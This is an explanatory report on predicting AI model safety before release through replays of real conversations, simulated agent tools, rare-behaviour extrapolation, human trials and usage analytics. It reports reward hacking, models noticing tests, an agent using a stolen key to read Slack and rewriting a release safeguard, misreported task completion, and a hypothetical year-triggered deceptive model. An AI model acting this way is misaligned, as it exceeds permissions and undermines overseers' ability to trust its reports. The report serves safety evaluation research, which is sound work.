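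The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The main suspected cause is that the team generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem it says it has since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a browsing tool, and tools are the hardest part of the product to reproduce.

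This finding is encouraging for safety cases because engineers can repair a replay environment but can't control what people ask. But the conversations compared were at most fifteen weeks apart. The GPT-5.2 ones date from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones from 12 to 26 March. The mix of requests mattered little over that winter, but this is weak evidence about changes that take a year or follow from a new feature.

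In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the model between releases, so not all of the variation reflects users. Williams and colleagues conclude that replaying only the most recent conversations would probably have worked better than the long window they chose.

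### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was also the study's only test of whether a replay can reveal a new kind of failure. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever earned reward in training even where its developers didn't want that. The team later found the behaviour by running its audit on GPT-5.1's replies to old GPT-5 conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. The old conversations only had to contain ordinary requests that led the new model into the failure, not examples of the failure itself.

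This was a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation depends on the audit recognising every new behaviour that appears ten times or more. Nobody has shown that it does, and this is most doubtful for behaviour that looks harmless in any single reply.

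### The uses that the replay left out

The study used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out the following:

- temporary chats;
- OpenAI's own employees;
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies;
- the API, through which other firms build products on the model;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- every conversation with an attached file.

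Privacy and technical limits explain some of these omissions, but together the omissions exclude many of the places where new uses are likely to begin. For example, a clinic uses the API to connect a model to its appointment system, and someone who wants an opinion on a scan or a tenancy agreement attaches a file. The results therefore cover one consumer chat product whose users kept using it in broadly the same ways. A safety case that cites them for a wider release needs separate evidence about the rest of that release.

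Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They say that new applications, world events, new third-party tools, privacy changes and the seasons can all make old conversations unrepresentative, and they describe every forecast as conditional on the conversations sampled. They also warn against treating the results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in a model's "affordances", meaning what it can do and act upon. For example, if a new model can book flights for the first time, past conversations will contain few requests to do so, because users knew it was pointless to ask.

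A developer can still prepare for growth in a known use by recalculating the weighted sum with a larger share for that use. In the invented case where medical requests rose from 2% to 15% of traffic, a replay of 200,000 conversations would have included about 4,000 medical ones. The developer could have used these to work out before release how little growth would invalidate the safety case, but not to predict that the growth would happen.

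Sample size is a second limit. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the bias. They caution that this would still fail if the danger came from a new ability that old conversations do not draw out, and they recommend using replay in addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

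The graders are a third source of doubt, because for several of the dishonesty categories they rely on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. "Made-up facts", for example, covers only statements that the reasoning shows the model had grounds to doubt. If later models reason less legibly, the measured rate of dishonesty could fall even if the behaviour stayed the same.

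### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested, or reasons as if it is. If a model behaved well only when tested, every pre-release result would be too optimistic. Replayed conversations should give fewer clues than invented ones, since real people wrote them.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a conversation came from a test. They searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks that someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the answer would be graded or monitored.

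| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy recognised traditional tests almost every time, usually from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write the answer to a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out what the model could do.

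The replay resembled real use on all three measures, and its rates were even slightly lower. A commenter on the forum announcement of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the rates differed because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens often in real use.

This comparison covered the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations whose earlier replies GPT-5.2 had also written. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the earlier replies may differ from those it would have written.

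### Replaying the work of coding agents

Sessions with an agent, a model with tools that let it act, are much harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and each result depends on the state of the world at that moment. The developer can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see what it does, because it might cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

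OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the tasks originally. In the test, GPT-5.5 redid them while GPT-5.4 simulated the tool results. The researchers gave the simulating model a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

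The team measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different judge might do better.

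There is some evidence that the replays are accurate as well as realistic. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real internal use. For GPT-5.5, the replay predicted more misbehaviour in most categories. Williams and colleagues did not compare that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release, so the agent version has not yet been tested the way the chat version was with GPT-5.4.

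OpenAI has continued to use replays. It published estimates for ordinary chat in its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, and warned that traffic drifts over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger exercise with agents, in which the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol.

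In one of the flagged tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system, without asking for permission. In another task, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked the release of unreviewed code. In both cases Astra misused the freedom it had been given to act on its own, and a test of only the wording of its final answer could easily miss this.

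Both models faced the same tasks, so comparing them is fairer than comparing two periods of real use. The absolute rates are less reliable. The judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier study. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original real tasks, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better because it noticed the test, although this check would miss any awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

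The company considers the exercise evidence mainly about its own internal use, because outside customers use agents differently. The same document reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less reliably than that of earlier models, which weakens the monitor that produced the counts.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of its traditional test runs at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those runs were not substantial evidence either way.

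### Old public conversations as a test of changed use

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat any of this work directly. They can instead use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations. Researchers collected these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. ChatGPT ran on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time.

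OpenAI used its recent models to replay about 100,000 real conversations, aiming to help outside auditors. The exercise also shows how using conversations that are two or three years out of date affects a forecast.

For ordinary chat, the forecasts were fairly accurate. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts using WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those using recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were weaker for comparing models, correctly identifying which of two would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

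Sheahan and Carroll, reporting on the same project, give larger errors. For the misalignment categories, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 for Williams and colleagues. The results differ because Sheahan and Carroll also included two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Across all their models and categories, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but a safety case based on fewer than 3 serious cases per 100,000 would need much more accurate forecasts.

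Replaying these old chats even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model had behaved that way when people wrote the messages. The forecasts were far worse for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered closest to the work of agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or misreporting a tool's output. They report that the errors in these categories were about 37 times those in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include all six, so it is safer to treat it as a sign that the forecasts failed badly than as a measure of the size of the errors.

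WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The forecasts thus remained accurate through two or three years of change in ordinary conversation, but not for agentic work, which barely existed when the data were collected. The comparison is imperfect because people who volunteer their chats for publication differ from ChatGPT's users in other ways too.

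Public data also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything that seemed misaligned. The resulting ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Everyday failures may really predict dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failures too. A safety case could use the result only if the first explanation is right, and the data don't show which is. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same order with a different judge, o3, but it is also an OpenAI model.

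### Extrapolating to behaviours too rare to sample

A replay of 200,000 conversations can't directly measure a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behaviours from a small sample by getting more information out of each prompt.

An ordinary test samples one answer per prompt and records whether it is harmful. But a model's answers vary, and a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. Even if no prompt in a test produces a harmful answer, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest suggests how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

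Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives reasons to expect that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the kind of prompt. On suitable axes this is a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend.

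In an invented case, the riskiest prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. A test of a thousand prompts might well show no failures. Between those two points, −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will succeed about 2% of the time, and the riskiest in a million about 5%.

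Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% were. The average error there was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is an improvement for safety, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

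Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* also tested whether a model would choose actions that increased its own power, prevented its shutdown or copied it elsewhere. The researchers varied the standing instructions that companies give a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical work, and asked the model to choose between two actions. In one example, the power-seeking choice is to create new policies and the other is to analyse existing ones. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

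Jones and colleagues could check extrapolations only up to a factor of a thousand, whereas going from a test of a thousand prompts to a billion daily queries requires a factor of a million. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has verified it. The line is also fitted to only ten prompts, so the forecast can change depending on which prompts happen to be sampled.

More importantly for this report, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Language models wrote the prompts in these experiments. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new settings for a model. Their method extends a replay to rarer events, but like a replay, it assumes that use will not change.

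Later work has mainly reduced the compute needed to measure rare failures. Pernice and Aranguri used a thirtieth of the usual number of samples to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, produces rare harmful behaviours. They did this by blending the model with a less safety-trained version of itself, in which the behaviours are more common.

Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues for examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, though his team had tested this only on very small models. His main concern is that a change in inputs can turn a rare failure into a common one. His example is a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Conversations recorded in 2026 would be unlikely to reveal the deception, however many a developer replayed.

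## Trials with people and what they show about testing models alone

A replay shows what a model writes next, but whether the answer helps or harms anyone depends on the person reading it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant about a pain in her calf. She doesn't mention last week's long flight because she doesn't know it matters. The assistant lists three possible causes and she settles on the mildest. If it advises her to see a doctor that day, she may insist the pain is only a strain until the assistant agrees, or stop reading after the first paragraph. A test that gives the model a complete description of the case and grades its reply leaves out both what she fails to mention and how she responds to the answer.

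Researchers can measure the difference with randomised trials, which randomly assign people to work with or without a model. Such a trial estimates r(u) in the weighted sum for a person and a model together, in one kind of use.

### Medical scenarios with and without a person

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models alone and with users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised each until they agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors then listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

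The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each judged one or two scenarios as if they were the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they based that choice on. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

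| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Models named a relevant condition less often when they worked from conversations with participants than when they were given the scenario directly, by about 26 percentage points on average. Participants' own answers named one less often still, by at least another 34 points. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who used models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

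Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

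Participants also had trouble picking the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better.

### Whether cheaper tests could have predicted the result

Scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

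In a repeat of the trial, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. How often they did so in each scenario was also unrelated to how often real participants did, so the simulation did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

The difference between simulated and real users matters for safety cases because developers often use simulated users to test long conversations cheaply. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They supplied all their details at once and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

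*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that agents did worse with simulated users than with real people on the hardest tasks, and better on moderately hard ones. A developer therefore can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### Newer models and better-informed users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

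A larger and more recent trial suggests that part of the loss is avoidable. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their real symptoms to one of five assistants built on Google's Gemini models between June 2025 and April 2026. One assistant, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most chat products do. The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information, and were about 28% more accurate on average. These four had the right condition among their top five in roughly 72% to 78% of cases, judged against diagnoses that participants later reported from a doctor or other professional.

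*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient says and what a model needs to know the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 outpatient study in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

Follow-up questions help with facts that users leave out, but they don't ensure that users understand the answer. Breda and colleagues graded the assistants' lists of diagnoses but did not measure what people concluded from them or did next. Their trial therefore provides little evidence about the second, larger loss in Bean and colleagues' results.

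The gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform with it may be smaller when those people know more about the subject. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. A safety case that relied on this result would need to assume that users have medical training.

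### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests on a model alone can also overstate a danger. The best models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

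The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

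The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A developer could cite this against the claim that these models made novices many times more capable, but not as proof that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since both models and people's skill in using them are improving.

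### Errors in either direction

In both trials, the models' scores alone poorly predicted what people achieved with the models. A developer whose safety case relied on the medical scores would have overestimated the product's safety, while one whose case relied on the biology scores might have overestimated its danger.

A person with a model can also outperform the model alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology tasks done entirely at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. On some tests, novices with access did better than the models by themselves. An inability argument based only on the model's own score would not account for what people can do with the model.

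Harmful answers don't always lead to measurable harm, because other people may catch them. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 reached the final medical record. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days. In Kenya, clinicians could check the model's advice before acting on it, but someone using a chat assistant at home usually has no clinician to do this.

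### How often people follow the advice

A model's wrong answers matter more often if users follow its advice. AISI tested whether they do in a trial with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

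Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. For advice that could have serious consequences, the figure was still above 60%. This undermines any assumption that users become much more careful when the stakes are high. However, 59.5% of the control group also reported following advice, and all these figures are self-reported.

The poor results in Bean and colleagues' trial are consistent with people following advice, because a person can choose the wrong suggestion from a model's list and act on it. The advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

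The trial also shows why it matters whether harm is counted by message or by participant. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, but they would have reached 22 participants, or about 1%, after a single conversation each. A filter removed these messages before anyone saw them, which was the right way to treat volunteers, but it means nobody knows how many would have followed the advice.

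A control group helps separate harm that a model causes from harm that would have happened anyway. About 6–8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of anxiety or depression at follow-up, and the rates were similar whether they had discussed a personal problem or a hobby. A developer who looked only at the advice conversations might have concluded that the advice made those participants' symptoms worse.

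### Effects that take weeks to appear

Some effects depend on repeated use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. All of them used GPT-4o.

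People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. They also socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot. At the same level of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage faded with longer daily use. A test limited to brief daily use could have made voice seem the safer design.

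The link with heavy use may not be causal, since participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the small changes they saw across all groups. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than in the cases of intense attachment that cause most concern.

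*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports new results from the same trial. Over the four weeks, participants' preferences about whom to confide in shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found a similar effect after just five minutes. Of the participants randomly assigned to share an emotional experience with an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The longer trial was useful because the short experiments could not show whether the preference would last.

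Repeated use can matter more than the feature a developer is testing. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied personalisation by having 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed to users came more from repeated contact than from personalisation, and a single session would have missed them.

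### What trials leave out

Someone has to think of a use before anyone can run a trial of it. Bean and colleagues could test medical advice because people were already asking chatbots for it. A trial can improve the estimate of r(u) for a known use, but it cannot estimate the share of traffic that will go to uses nobody has thought of.

Recruited participants also differ from users in trouble. Bean and colleagues paid people £2.25 to imagine an illness, so nobody was in pain or afraid. Luettgau and colleagues studied only single conversations with people from the general population, partly for ethical reasons, and say their findings do not extend to vulnerable people over long periods. Breda and colleagues studied real symptoms, but in volunteers who owned a fitness tracker.

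Trials can also be too small to detect rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 2,302 people came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 130 per 100,000 people (the 95% upper limit, by the rule of three).

Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers behind the medical trial, argues in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026) that AI systems need rigorous testing with real users, just as new medicines need clinical trials. But a chat product, unlike a medicine, may soon change after its trial because it runs on a different model. Bean and colleagues published their paper in a journal almost sixteen months after they finished collecting data, and by then ChatGPT was running on the GPT-5 series. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and Hong and colleagues added them partway through.

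Trials before release therefore tend to be small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that tested whether the company's new model gave novices more help planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, another company's model, did. The trial had few participants and no laboratory work, and Reflection states that the results are not statistically significant. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

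## How deployed assistants turn out to be used

After release, a developer no longer has to guess what people will ask, because their conversations pass through its servers. But there are too many conversations for staff to read. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Many messages also contain things people would not want a stranger to see. Developers therefore rely on usage analytics, the automated, aggregated study of what people do with a released system. Models read the conversations, and staff normally see only totals and summaries. Developers can use these results to estimate the shares p(u) in the weighted sum, which they cannot learn from testing the model.

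### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude.

1. Extract features. A model describes each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Simpler features, such as the number of messages, need only counting.
2. Cluster. Software turns each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions end up close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into groups, assigning each one to the group whose average is nearest.
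3. Summarise. A model looks at sample conversations from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Further rounds arrange thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.
4. Drop small clusters. Clio discards every group that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

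Clio sorts conversations by topic without needing a list of uses beforehand, so it can find uses that the developer never considered. In a million Claude conversations, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at over 10%. Smaller categories included interpreting dreams, running a fantasy role-playing game and modelling traffic flow. To check the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to repeat it often.

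### Why a rare new use can disappear

The fourth step protects people whose conversations would otherwise be recognisable, but it can also hide new uses while they are rare. Suppose that Clio samples a million conversations and drops every group with fewer than 100 (an invented threshold). A use that accounts for 10 conversations per million will not appear. If the product handles 500 million conversations a week, that use already occurs 5,000 times a week, and an error rate of 1% would produce 50 failures a week. If the use doubles every month, it will pass the threshold in the fourth month, when it occurs 80,000 times a week.

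Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster can hide even a large group of users. If a clinic sends thousands of patients' questions through a single account, the questions may form a clear cluster that the system then discards.

A rare use can also disappear at the second step, clustering. K-means puts every conversation into some group, so a few questions about adjusting an insulin pump may end up in a large cluster about diet and health. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that broad labels can obscure important subtopics. They also say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

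A developer could reduce the problem by publishing the total share of conversations in the dropped groups. That figure would reveal little about any person, and it would show how much of the traffic the analysis can't describe. The Good-Turing estimate is somewhat similar, since it uses the number of kinds seen only once to estimate what share of a population belongs to kinds not yet seen.

When Anthropic's safety staff investigate misuse, they switch off the size limits, and a few authorised people can trace the results to individual accounts. This is how they found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. They also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer, because they doubted they had foreseen every risk. The hidden uses are therefore mainly a problem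 for outsiders, including anyone reviewing a safety case from published figures.

The same system revealed weaknesses in Anthropic's filters for harmful content. The filters often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as dangerous and often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. These errors suggest that a filter's reliability may depend on how the assistant is used, so filters may be a less certain safeguard for new uses.

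### Google's provably private alternative

Clio's privacy depends on Anthropic following its own rules. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that outsiders can check. A device encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. Only those programs can obtain the key, and they run in hardware that Google can't look into. A small language model labels each upload, and another program adds random noise to the totals before releasing them. Google has used the system to see what topics transcripts in its Recorder app cover.

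The guarantee is called differential privacy. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one upload, and any set of possible results S,

Pr(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′ is in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the operator fixes in advance. One person's upload can therefore hardly affect what the analyst sees.

This also limits what the analyst can learn about a new use. Suppose that the use occurs in k uploads and that the system reports only labels it finds in the data. Without those uploads, the label has no chance of appearing. Adding them one at a time, and applying the inequality each time, shows that the probability of its appearing is at most

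δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

With invented values of ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100 million, the label has less than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after five uploads, and at most about a 1 in 8,000 chance after ten. The guarantee stops limiting this chance only at 19 uploads. The privacy proof therefore also shows that the analyst will almost certainly miss a use that only a few people have tried. The system can count a use, with some noise, if the analyst names it in advance, but that requires someone to have already thought of it.

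### How fast the mix of uses changes

The largest study of ordinary ChatGPT use is a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard. It sampled 1.58 million messages at random from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Automated classifiers labelled the messages, and HBS AI Institute quotes the paper's statement that no one on the research team ever saw their content.

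Gizmodo reports that work fell from about 47% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 27% a year later, while other uses rose from 53% to 73%. Both kinds of use were still growing, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, so work's share fell because non-work use grew faster.

The mix of users also changed. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

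A test set that matched ChatGPT's traffic in June 2024 would have had far too large a share of work requests a year later. The shift toward personal requests could have raised or lowered the overall misbehaviour rate, depending on how many of them were about illness and family conflict and how many were about recipes and films.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, tracks changes over shorter periods. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) assigned conversations to tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of tasks in American occupations, and compared one week in February with data from November 2025. In those three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%.

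Anthropic attributes part of the change to students on winter break and part to new, more casual users. Coding was also moving from the chat site to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out around the time of the February sample, so better models may have attracted some of the new use. But the school holiday would have changed the figures whichever model was in use.

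Almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples. This is encouraging for testing before release, because a developer can prepare for growth in a use it already knows. However, the tasks come from O*NET, which describes existing jobs. A use that isn't part of any job can't appear as a new task, however popular it becomes, so the result is weak evidence about how often people invent personal uses.

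Some parts of the API traffic changed faster. The share used for automated sales outreach at least doubled in three months, and so did the share used for automated trading and market monitoring. A mistake in either can cost money before anyone notices it.

The June 2026 edition uses continuous sampling, which shows changes within a week or even a day. Anthropic found that personal use of its chat and office products rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more medical questions and requests for emotional support. This swing is about twice as large as the change between November and February. A pilot that ran only from Monday to Friday would substantially underestimate personal use.

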